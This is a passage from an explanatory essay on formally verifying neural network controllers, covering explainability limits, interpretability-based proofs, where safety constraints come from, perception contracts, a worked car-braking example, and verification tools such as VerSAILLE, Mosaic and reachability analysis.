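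But if the weights are frozen, the hardware is accurate and the car stays within the stated conditions, every question about what the network outputs has the same answer for both. A safety authority that certifies the controller under those conditions doesn't need to know how it works.

### The length of a faithful explanation

Some researchers argue that nobody can completely explain a capable system at all. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality from which they conclude that four things can't all be true:

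- the environment is complex
- the system performs well
- the explanation is completely faithful
- people can understand the explanation

A completely faithful explanation, in their sense, is a text from which a fixed program can compute the probability of every output to any desired precision. They don't try to define understanding. They assume only that an explanation people can understand must be short. Their theorem says that, for every input x and output y,

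−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives output y for input x. The explanation e has |e| characters, each taking up to L bits to store. C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c is the same for every system.

The inequality is based on an idea from data compression. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the probability of each output, and then needs only about −log Q(y|x) more bits to identify the actual output, y. The explanation and those bits together form a program that produces y. If y has no short program, either the explanation is long or the system gave y a low probability, which is poor performance if y was the right output.

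The premise about the environment fails for a small controller. A three-line program computes the braking from the gap and the speed, so C(b|d, v) is small and the three lines can be short, accurate and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result does not apply to simple environments.

The theorem also restricts large controllers very little. A program can produce any output by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) can exceed the length of y by at most a constant. If the braking command is a 32-bit number, the theorem can require an explanation of at most about 32 bits, apart from constants, whether the network has ten parameters or a hundred million. For a chatbot, it can require an explanation about as long as the longest reply, which people can presumably read. The theorem can restrict image generators more, because their outputs run to millions of bits.

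The conclusion may still be right for large language models. Suzuki and Wang say there is little hope of computing their measure of complexity in practice. They point instead to the history of machine-generated text, which was not good until models became very large. They also calculate that a person who read nonstop for a year would take in about 4 billion bits. At that rate, reading the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits each, would take seven years.

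The same calculation gives a very different result for an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, which has 13,000 parameters. If each parameter counts as a word, a person reading at 238 words a minute, the speed Suzuki and Wang use, could read them all in under an hour. Few people would understand the network any better afterwards. So a complete and reasonably short description can still fail to explain a network, as the mechanistic critics say.

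However, Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem also covers explanations of a network's internal states, if the states count as part of the output, so it gives those critics no advantage. They advise explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. A proved constraint such as b ≥ 4 fits that advice well.

### Rules and expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues from the history of expert systems. These programs, popular in the 1980s, consisted of if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

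1. Suppose that somebody could fully explain a language model.
2. Then a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that no such rules can capture.

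The fourth step is the weak one. Hand-written expert systems were less capable than language models, but rules extracted from a network needn't be. Bollig's formula for a ReLU network, for instance, is as capable as the network, though it is unreadable when the network is large. Cheng would need to show that no readable equivalent exists, and the failure of hand-written rules doesn't show that. Even if none exists, readable rules might still cover much of what makes the model valuable.

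For the braking controller, the fourth step is false. The complete characterisation is a three-line expert system that does exactly what the network does.

Cheng also gives a reason why rules might not capture some skills. In an old Chinese story, a cook cuts up an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the space between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force he applies, which all depend on one another. Cheng thinks discrete rules can't capture such continuously linked quantities, and extends the claim to robots that learn high-dimensional skills.

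But a rule can contain a formula. "If v < d < 2v, then b = v − 0.5d" links the gap and the speed continuously and fits on one line. The cook's difficulty more likely comes from the number of variables and the complexity of their relations, though Cheng explicitly denies this. Cheng probably wouldn't call a controller with two inputs high-dimensional, but would use the term for a network that steers from camera images.

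Cheng adds that language models can't explain themselves either, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. That theorem concerns which statements a formal system can prove. It doesn't prevent a system from containing a full description of itself. For example, a program can print its own complete text.

### Behavioural contracts

A defender of constraints can accept the mechanistic objection and still say that it concerns only one use of explanations. Engineers already choose many components by their behaviour. A voltage regulator's data sheet gives the output voltage over a range of input voltages, loads and temperatures, and designers seldom need to see the circuit inside. Two manufacturers can sell interchangeable regulators with different circuits, much like the two braking networks. Cheng, too, observes that engineers often use things before they understand them, as James Watt did when he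 improved the steam engine without a mature theory of heat.

The comparison with components has a weakness, because the regulator's manufacturer understands the circuit and can investigate a bad batch, while possibly nobody understands a trained network in that way, including the people who trained it. Engineers also have physical reasons to expect that a regulator tested at 20°C and 30°C will work at 25°C. They have no such reason to trust a network between two tested inputs, although a proof can cover the untested inputs within the stated range. Behavioural contracts are therefore good enough for using a network but less adequate for maintaining one.

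### Using the mechanism to shorten the proof

Understanding a network's internals can also make it easier to prove what the network does. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

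There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but requires no understanding and a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues examined the weights to find out how the networks worked. Each network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. Using the network's structure, they proved that a correct answer on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, guarantees a correct answer on the more varied sequences built from them. A program then needs to check only the simpler sequences. Other proofs used more of the mechanism to avoid checking even those one by one. These are averages over the 151 networks:

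| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is under five percentage points lower. But an average accuracy of 95% doesn't identify which inputs fail, so it is much weaker than a rule like b ≥ 4, which holds throughout the engineers' box.

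The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they simplify the network. They treat small, poorly understood parts as noise, and their guarantees must hold even if that noise does as much harm as possible. In one case, Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately. Each error was small, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

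Later studies applied the method to other arithmetic tasks. Yip and colleagues found that a layer of 512 ReLU units in a "pizza" network approximates an integral, with each unit contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers. Their method's running time grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to judge between rival explanations. Two earlier teams had explained differently how small networks learn to combine permutations, such as reorderings of five objects. Neither explanation was enough to prove a useful level of accuracy. A new explanation that combined parts of both led to a proof that was three times faster than running every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy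 for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, since an accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simple one a shorter proof. Even researchers who care mainly about mechanisms therefore have a reason to want proved statements about behaviour, because failing to prove anything from a plausible explanation suggests that it may be wrong or incomplete.

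In all these studies, people had to work out each network's mechanism and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which breaks down the activity in many layers of a network into a shared set of features. The proof tracks the crosscoder's error, the difference between the real activity and its reconstruction, from layer to layer. Each layer can amplify the error from the layer before and add its own. If every layer can double an error, one introduced in the first of ten layers could be 512 times larger after the last.

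Much of the added error arises when several features affect the same unit at once. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders so that one feature would dominate each unit, using a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. When they kept only the strongest feature at each unit, the layer retained 60% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. They can prove meaningful bounds for a single layer this way, but the errors are still too large to do so for the whole model.

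## Whether the right constraints can be written down

The proof that the braking network satisfies b ≥ 4 has no bearing on whether 4 is the right number. School physics suggests that it isn't. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres, so stopping within a gap d requires

b ≥ v²/(2d)

The least demanding point in the engineers' box, a gap of 20 m at 15 m/s, requires braking at about 5.6 m/s², so a car that brakes at 4 m/s² will hit a stationary vehicle ahead from every starting point in the box. At 20 m and 30 m/s the formula gives 22.5 m/s², more than twice what ordinary brakes can deliver.

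But 4 m/s² may be far too much braking if the vehicle ahead is moving. The right amount depends on that vehicle's speed, which the network doesn't receive, so nobody can write the right rule using only d, v and b. Using physical quantities made it easy for the engineers to write their rule and prove that the network follows it, but they still need a reason to believe the rule is right.

### Where constraints come from

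Most constraints on physical controllers come from one of five sources:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Laws of physics | If the vehicle ahead is stationary, b ≥ v²/(2d) |
| An older controller or lookup table | At every entry in the ACAS Xu table, the network gives the same advice as the table |
| Expert rules | If the road bends strongly to the right, the network never steers strongly to the left |
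| Traffic law | The gap is long enough to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly |
| Operational design domain | The system is active only on motorway sections without roadworks |

A one-line constraint from physics can cover infinitely many cases. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), written jointly by German companies and universities, points out that a person who finds a situation uncontrollable knows at once that it would also be uncontrollable at a higher speed or with a heavier vehicle. The roadmap lists as an open problem how to guarantee that a trained network obeys known physics when engineers can't fully describe the system.

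A lookup table defines the correct output for every entry. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes how researchers compute such a table by modeling an encounter between aircraft as a series of choices with uncertain outcomes and finding the best action for each situation. A constraint taken from the table doesn't restrict the network's output between entries, and it reproduces any mistakes in the table.

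Traffic law needs more interpretation. German law generally requires a distance from which a driver can stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. One well-known attempt to turn this kind of duty into a formula is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, cite as a model with provable guarantees. RSS requires

d ≥ vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − w²/(2b_max)

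where w is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes that the car behind may accelerate at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or more, while the vehicle ahead brakes at b_max or less. Take both speeds as 20 m/s, ρ as 0.5 s, a as 2 m/s² and b_max as 8 m/s². If b_min is 4 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 m, but if b_min is 6 m/s² it is 22 m. The law contains none of these numbers, so somebody has to choose them.

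Some of the preconditions that come from the operational design domain are also hard to state exactly. SafeTRANS describes a hypothetical system for roundabouts that manufacturers approve only for countries where drivers mostly keep to their lanes, and that switches itself off in cities like Rome. No sensor measures whether drivers mostly keep to their lanes, so engineers would have to choose a statistic and a threshold.

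Rueß and Burton point out that training data is a specification too, because each example fixes the intended output for one input. Covering the domain this way takes many examples, since even 30 yes-or-no features, such as rain or a cyclist nearby, have over a billion combinations. They also doubt how much written specifications can capture, since machine learning is most successful where people find it hard to state concisely what they want.

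### Aircraft braking distance

An aircraft that needs more runway than it has should abandon the landing and go around. Software can estimate the braking distance in advance, and using a surrogate, a small network that imitates a slower calculation, takes less computing time. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban works through a toy surrogate with 12 hidden ReLU units. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope, each scaled from −1 to 1. The network compares its estimate with the runway length and recommends landing or going around.

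Urban writes out two properties. For a runway length of 2,500, the first is an ordinary constraint:

for all inputs in the box, the network recommends landing

Interval bounds can't show whether this constraint holds. It requires the difference between the two scores to be positive, and the bounds only place that difference between −6,171 and 5,000.

The second property compares two inputs:

if two inputs differ only in altitude, the network makes the same recommendation for both

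Urban's analysis finds a counterexample for a runway length of 1,864. With the other five inputs at certain extreme values, the network gives a distance of about 1,656 at the lowest altitude and 1,864.15 at the highest, so the recommendation switches from landing to going around. On this small network, with the finest partition of the input space, methods based on linear bounds analysed the whole space in about two seconds, while methods based on intervals took between 9 and 65 seconds and left at least 15% of it unresolved.

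Whether the counterexample is a fault in the network depends on what "altitude" means. The recommendation should depend on the height of the airfield, because thinner air slows a landing aircraft less, but not on the aircraft's height when the software makes its estimate. Urban's wording suggests that "altitude" means the aircraft's height, but the formula is the same for both meanings.

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) proposes a different requirement for surrogates, with a car's braking distance among its examples:

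for all x in the domain, surrogate(x) ≥ model(x)

Any error relative to the model that the surrogate replaces is then on the safe side, but if that model underestimates the distance on a wet road, the surrogate may too. A surrogate that returned 100 km for every input would satisfy the safety condition, so the method separately tries to keep the estimate close to the model's.

### Robot controllers

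RoboStar, a research group at the University of York, writes specifications for a robot's whole control software. Its modelling language, RoboChart, represents the software as state machines with an exact mathematical meaning. *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2024) extends RoboChart to software that contains trained ReLU networks.

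One of their examples is a network that reads the slope of the floor and sets a motor's voltage to keep the robot's speed steady. The motor needs at least 1 V to start moving. If the network's output y runs from 0 to 1, they suggest setting the voltage to

V = 5y + 1

which lies between 1 V and 6 V whatever the weights are. But with this formula the network can never stop the robot. Another part of the software presumably cuts the power, and a specification of the network alone would leave that out.

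Their case study is an inverted pendulum, the balancing problem that a Segway has to solve. The specification comes from an existing PID controller, a conventional design that corrects an error according to its size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A network can replace this controller if it stays within a stated error ε. In simplified form:

for all x, |f(x) − PID(x)| ≤ ε

Robot software must also do things in the right order, and a constraint on a single output can't express that. Attala and colleagues use reactive contracts, which have three parts: a condition on the state at the start, a condition that holds while the software is waiting (for example, which events it must not refuse), and a condition on the finished run. They translate each contract into several input-output constraints, which they check with the network verifier Marabou and the theorem prover Isabelle.

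Many people who build robots don't read formal logic, so RoboStar's tools also accept properties in controlled English, a restricted form of English in which each sentence has one fixed meaning. Roboticists are more likely to notice that a property is wrong if they can read it. *RoboCertProb* (2024) adds probabilities to this controlled English and applies it to an industrial painting robot and an agricultural robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes how the tools pass properties written in controlled English to model checkers and report the results.

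### A camera as the input

Under the expert rule, if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never steers strongly to the left. The limit on steering is easy to formalise because the steering angle is a number, but the bend in the road would have to be expressed as a condition on perhaps a million pixel values. A right-hand bend can appear at noon, at night or in the rain, so no particular pixel has to be light or dark. Turning the camera slightly changes almost every pixel value, even though the road still bends the same way.

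Putting bounds on each pixel doesn't solve the problem. Tight bounds describe only one photograph and its near copies. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues used loose bounds in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, they always got counterexamples, but these were images without texture, unlike anything a camera records on a road, and experts rejected them.

Their method, published in 2020, replaces the missing formula with a second network:

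1. People label a set of images according to whether the road bends strongly to the right.
2. The researchers train a small network, the characteriser, to reproduce these labels. Its input is the activity of a late layer of the driving network, not the image.
3. They record the range of each unit's activity in that layer over the training images, and sometimes the range of the difference between neighbouring units.
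4. A verifier searches these ranges for a pattern of activity that the characteriser labels "bends right" and from which the remaining layers produce "steer strongly left".

If the verifier proves that no such pattern exists, the rule holds under certain assumptions. The verifier has to analyse only the last few layers, so the millions of units before them don't slow it down.

The first assumption is that neuron activity stays within the recorded ranges when the car is on the road. A monitor can check this during driving and raise a warning if the activity leaves those ranges. The second is that the characteriser is right about every image, including those it has never seen, which no monitor can check. Cheng and colleagues therefore offer a weaker, statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses it.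 Even this guarantee requires the driving network to behave safely on any training images that the characteriser misses.

The figure 1 − γ can be high even when the proof leaves out many of the images it is meant to cover. Suppose 5% of all images show a strong right-hand bend and the characteriser misses a fifth of them. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, although the proof doesn't cover one in five of the images with a strong bend.

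Cheng and colleagues applied the method to an Audi network that computes the next point for a car to steer towards, using data from a section of the A9 motorway in Germany. They proved, under the assumptions above, that the network never directs the car to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never directs the car straight on at such bends, and they suspect that the network itself is the reason. For some other properties, such as whether there is traffic in the next lane, the characteriser did little better than chance, probably because the driving network has discarded this information by its last layers. The method can therefore only express preconditions that the network still represents. This is a serious limitation because engineers would particularly want to check a network that ignores something important.

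### Modelling the camera

Engineers can avoid defining a set of images by stating the precondition in physical terms, such as "gaps from 5 m to 60 m", and modelling how each situation looks to the camera. The camera model's output becomes the controller's input, and the verifier analyses the model and controller together.

Geometry can provide the model for simple scenes. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) does this for an aircraft that lands by camera, with a controller of two layers of 128 units each. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) derives linear bounds on each pixel from changes to the objects in a scene, then carries these bounds through the controller and the vehicle's motion.

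Other researchers train a network to generate the images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) verified a car's emergency braking using such a network. With a controller that acts ten times a second, analysing one step at a time guaranteed safety for 390 states. Analysing three steps together raised this to 5,739 but increased the computing time from 125 to 374 hours on a graphics processor. Simulation found another 3,521 states to be unsafe.

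The usual image generator, a generative adversarial network, varies its pictures according to random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof that covers all those numbers doesn't correspond to any stated range of weather or light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead trains a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting. The precondition can then be "for every state in this range, under all lighting in that range". This generator reproduced new images more accurately than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

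They also combined several kinds of analysis into a new verification procedure. The best earlier verifier had left 38% of the states in the greyscale version of the braking problem undecided, and the new procedure decided all of them with the same image generator. With their own generator, it decided over 80% of the states in the colour version, for which nobody had reported results before. States from which the car fails also count as decided, so these figures don't measure how safe the car is.

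Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the generator's images match those from the real camera. They trained it on images from a simulator, so a real camera with a dirty lens may produce images that the generator never does. The proof is stricter than necessary in allowing the lighting to change independently at every step, since real light seldom flickers from one extreme to the other.

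### Perception contracts

Many vehicles have one network that estimates physical quantities from images and a separate controller that acts on the estimates. Rueß and Burton show how to derive a constraint on the first from a requirement on the second. They work backwards from the safe states S to the weakest precondition, the set of all estimates for which the controller keeps the system safe:

for all x in S, perception(x) is in wp(controller)(S)

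The same reasoning works for the engineers' rule. At 15 m/s the braking network satisfies b ≥ 4 as long as the gap it receives is at most 22 m, since 15 − 0.5 × 22 = 4. When the true gap is 20 m, the camera software can therefore overestimate it by up to 2 m without causing the network to break the rule. This gives engineers a constraint on perception error, measured in metres, although someone still has to show that the software meets it.

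Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a perception contract for this purpose. The contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every stated environment, the perception software's estimate for x is in M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the next state is still safe.

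Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the physics. Conformance concerns real images, so they check it on data instead. The contract therefore leaves conformance as the only unproved condition in the argument.

A moving car's controller has only an estimate of the car's true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. They work out which true states could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of these. For example, if the estimated gap can be wrong by up to 2 m either way, the controller treats an estimate of 15 m as 13 m when braking. The researchers learned the set of possible states from data and tested the method in simulated cruise control in several kinds of weather. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system became unsafe. They attribute the other 12 to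 failures of conformance. The corrected cars took only 2.8% longer on average, so they weren't safe merely because they drove very slowly.

### What authorities require

Established standards assume that engineers can write the specification first. Rueß and Burton argue that neither DO-178C, for aircraft software, nor ISO 26262, for cars, applies readily to systems that learn. They describe a proposed alternative, overarching properties, under which a developer must also show that the intended behaviour "is properly captured". In 2022 this alternative did not seem to have been widely adopted for certification. In its non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the operational design domain, set requirements for the data and the model, and verify the trained model against them.

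Road regulators sometimes provide the constraint. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, sets a minimum following distance for each speed. At 60 km/h it is 26.7 m, so a car at that speed in the engineers' box is already too close. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must restore the distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. A verifier can use the minimum distance as written, but "harsh" and "next opportunity" would first need precise definitions.

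### Faults and ways to find them

Suppose a vehicle cuts in 18 m ahead at 60 km/h. The engineers' rule requires braking of at least 4 m/s², but the UN regulation rules out harsh braking outside an emergency. If engineers define "harsh" as more than 3 m/s², no output satisfies both rules. Any network will violate one of them, and the violation will look like a fault in the network. A solver can find such conflicts before anyone trains the network, by searching for an input at which no output satisfies every rule.

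Thresholds are harder to check, because a constraint with the wrong number can still be internally consistent. It helps to derive the same requirement in another way and see whether the network satisfies both versions. In the engineers' box, the braking network satisfies b ≥ v²/(2d) only where the gap in metres equals the speed in metres per second. A verifier would prove the engineers' rule and return a counterexample to the physics-based one, and someone would have to work out which was wrong, as people did with ACAS Xu.

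A specification can be incomplete because no rule covers a situation or because nobody recorded a relevant variable. A solver can find uncovered situations by searching the operational design domain for inputs outside every precondition, such as a gap of 21 m, but it can't find unrecorded variables. For example, SafeTRANS describes a database that labels people on the road as pedestrians without distinguishing adults from children. A system built on it could predict that a child chasing a ball will stop at the kerb. Rueß and Burton describe a practice from road-vehicle safety in which engineers search for new unsafe scenarios, but nobody can be sure when they have found enough.

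A proof can also succeed vacuously, because no input meets the precondition. If an engineer enters the speed range as 54 to 108, in km/h, for a network whose speed input stops at 50 m/s, the precondition is never true and every network passes. The engineer can detect this by running the verifier on the opposite constraint, b < 4, under the same precondition. If both proofs succeed, no input meets the precondition. Chip designers have used similar checks since the 1990s, when Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of the properties of a new design typically passed vacuously at first.

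A useless controller may satisfy the specification. *NNLander-VeriF* requires only that the aircraft never enter an unsafe region, so an aircraft that flew away from the runway could satisfy it. To rule out a car that always brakes and stops, Miao and colleagues ask that their correction interfere as little as possible, but they admit that interference is hard to measure. Akinwande and colleagues require every run to reach a goal as well as avoid unsafe states, so a car that never moves fails unless it starts at the goal.

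Engineers can look for this fault by testing the specification on controllers they know to be bad. Their rule accepts constant braking at 40 m/s² and also b = 4 + d, which brakes less as the gap closes. They could exclude both by adding an upper limit on braking and requiring that braking never decrease as the gap closes. A car that always brakes at 4 m/s² would still satisfy all three rules, so they would also need a rule against braking on an open road.

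## Whether constraints on the network make the physical system safe

Suppose that the car with the braking network approaches a stationary obstacle on a straight road. The gap shrinks at the car's speed, and the speed falls at the rate of braking:

d′ = −v

v′ = −b

The car starts 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the network first brakes at 5 m/s². The braking rises to 7 m/s² over the first 0.93 s, by which time the gap d is 14.1 m and the speed v is 14.1 m/s. After that, d is numerically smaller than v, and the braking in m/s² is half the speed in m/s, whatever the gap, so it weakens as the car slows. The car hits the obstacle 2.3 s after the start, at 7.0 m/s (25 km/h).

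Steady braking at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, would have stopped the car in 25 m. Yet the network never violated the engineers' constraint. The rule b ≥ 4 applies only when the gap is at most 20 m and the speed is at least 15 m/s. The car met both conditions for about a quarter of a second, and it braked at about 7 m/s² during that time. Extending the rule to all speeds would have changed little, because the braking fell below 4 m/s² only in the last 2 m.

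### A constraint derived from the physics

If the brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s², a car at speed v needs at least v²/16 metres to stop. The states from which it can still avoid the obstacle are therefore those with

d ≥ v²/16

Before the crash, the car leaves this set 6.8 m from the obstacle, at a speed of 10.4 m/s. Until then, full braking would have prevented the crash, but the network was braking at only 5.2 m/s².

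A better constraint makes the network brake fully before the car crosses that boundary. Suppose that the controller chooses a braking level every half second. In that time the car travels 0.5v − 0.125b metres and loses 0.5b of its speed. If it is still moving afterwards, the choice was acceptable as long as full braking from the new state would stop the car in time:

d − 0.5v + 0.125b ≥ (v − 0.5b)²/16

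For b = 8 this reduces to d ≥ v²/16, so every safe state has at least one acceptable choice. Each acceptable choice leads to another safe state, where the same argument applies, so a controller that always makes an acceptable choice never hits the obstacle.

The condition shows that 4 was a poor choice. At a gap of 20 m, a car at 15 m/s needs to brake at only about 1.5 m/s² for the next half second, while a car at 17 m/s needs 6 m/s². At 18 m/s the stopping distance is 20.25 m, so no braking will prevent a collision. The earlier rule from school physics, b ≥ v²/(2d), would also keep the car safe, but it requires a car at 20 m/s to start braking at 2 m/s² when the obstacle is still 100 m away, a distance at which the new condition does not yet require braking.

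The braking network does not satisfy the new constraint. With 10 m left and a speed of 12 m/s, the car can stop in 9 m, so the state is safe, and the network brakes at 6 m/s². Half a second later the car has 4.75 m left and a speed of 9 m/s, but it needs 5.06 m to stop. Finding this counterexample does not require simulating a drive. The new constraint is still an input-output constraint on the network alone, but a proof that a network satisfies it also applies to the moving car.

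It is also nonlinear, because it contains v², and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Engineers could replace the curve v²/16 with a straight line, for instance by checking only states with d ≥ 1.25v, all of which are safe at speeds up to 20 m/s. But this leaves out many safe states near the boundary, where a wrong decision matters most, including the counterexample at 10 m and 12 m/s.

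### From a control envelope to a network constraint

The acceptable braking levels for each gap and speed form a control envelope, which specifies the control actions proved to keep the system safe in each physical state. Control engineers have worked out envelopes for many machines. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method, VerSAILLE, that turns an envelope into a constraint on a network.

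The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix computer decisions with motion described by differential equations. Its central formula, [program] condition, means that the condition holds after every possible run of the program. For the car, the claim to prove is roughly

safe start → [(control; motion)*] no collision

where the star stands for any number of repetitions. VerSAILLE then works as follows:

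1. Engineers describe the system as a loop. The controller picks any action in the envelope, and the physics then runs for at most T seconds before the next decision.
2. They prove the formula with a theorem prover, KeYmaera X. The proof needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through each repetition and rules out a collision.
3. A procedure called ModelPlex translates the envelope into an arithmetic formula that relates the current state to the chosen action.
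4. A verifier searches for a state in which the invariant is true and the network's action breaks the formula.
5. If there is no such state, the network can take the place of the envelope in the loop, and the system is safe for unlimited time.

The last step relies on a theorem by Teuber and colleagues, which shows that for any network of the usual kinds, there is a program in the logic that behaves exactly as the network does. If the verifier finds no counterexample, the envelope already allows everything this program can do from a safe state, so the safety proof for the envelope also covers the network. Engineers need to prove the envelope safe only once, and can then check each retrained network against the same constraint.

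Their running example is adaptive cruise control behind a vehicle that moves at constant speed. With p for the gap, v for the relative speed and B for the maximum braking, the invariant is

p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²

which for B = 8 is the condition d ≥ v²/16 again.

### Proving curved constraints

The resulting constraints contain squares, products, and many clauses joined by "and" and "or". Mosaic, a second procedure by Teuber and colleagues, breaks them into queries that an ordinary verifier can check.

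Mosaic encloses each curve between straight segments. It then divides the inputs into regions according to which of the linear conditions hold, and sends the verifier one query per region, so no region is analysed twice. For one aircraft network, rewriting the constraint in the obvious way could produce up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

The straight segments can produce false alarms, inputs that violate the approximation but not the real constraint. A ReLU network computes a single linear formula in a region around any given counterexample. To remove false alarms, Mosaic substitutes that formula for the network and uses a general solver to check whether the exact, curved constraint fails anywhere in the region. This check involves only the controller's few inputs, not its hundreds of units, so the solver can usually complete it. Mosaic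 is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks, and it can list every region in which the network acts unsafely.

The researchers gave six general solvers a cruise-control network with 256 units and its curved constraint as one formula. None reached an answer, even with up to 12 hours allowed, while Mosaic reached one in 87 seconds.

### What the proofs found

That network took unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. The researchers retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions that Mosaic had found. The retrained network was provably safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency braking system could take over. The counterexamples were useful for retraining the controller as well as for rejecting a bad one. The example is more a benchmark than a model of a realistic car, because it allows braking of up to 100, about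 ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

A second case concerns aircraft. The networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, unlike those of ACAS Xu, which advise turns. Each has 270 units, and there is one for each previous piece of advice. The danger is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Other researchers had already proved an envelope for this problem, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse it. They considered intruders in level flight and left out the advice "clear of conflict":

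| Previous advice | Result | Regions with unsafe advice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Four stronger versions of these | Unsafe | 5,259 to 11,323 each | 3.66 to 4.89 h |

In one counterexample, the network changes its advice from climb to descend, which leads to a near collision 6 seconds later. The two safe results hold only for intruders in level flight. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for those two networks as well.

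The third network steers a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. A crash requires a particular sequence of gusts, and such sequences almost never occurred in the simulator because it drew each gust independently at random. Whether this makes the network unacceptable depends on the real wind, because a pattern that is rare in the simulator may be common near a mountain. A proof that covers every pattern holds however common each one is.

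These results answer one of Sifakis's doubts, but only for small controllers. Verifying the network can establish that the machine it steers is safe, within a model of that machine, and can expose faults that extensive testing missed. However, someone had to supply the envelope. Teuber and colleagues say that a shortage of controllers that are safe for unlimited time now limits further case studies.

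### Reachability analysis

Researchers without an envelope can calculate which states the system could reach. They start with a set X₀ that contains every possible starting state, then compute a set X₁ that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then X₂, and so on. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing these sets exactly is generally intractable, so the tools compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain the exact ones. If none of the larger sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

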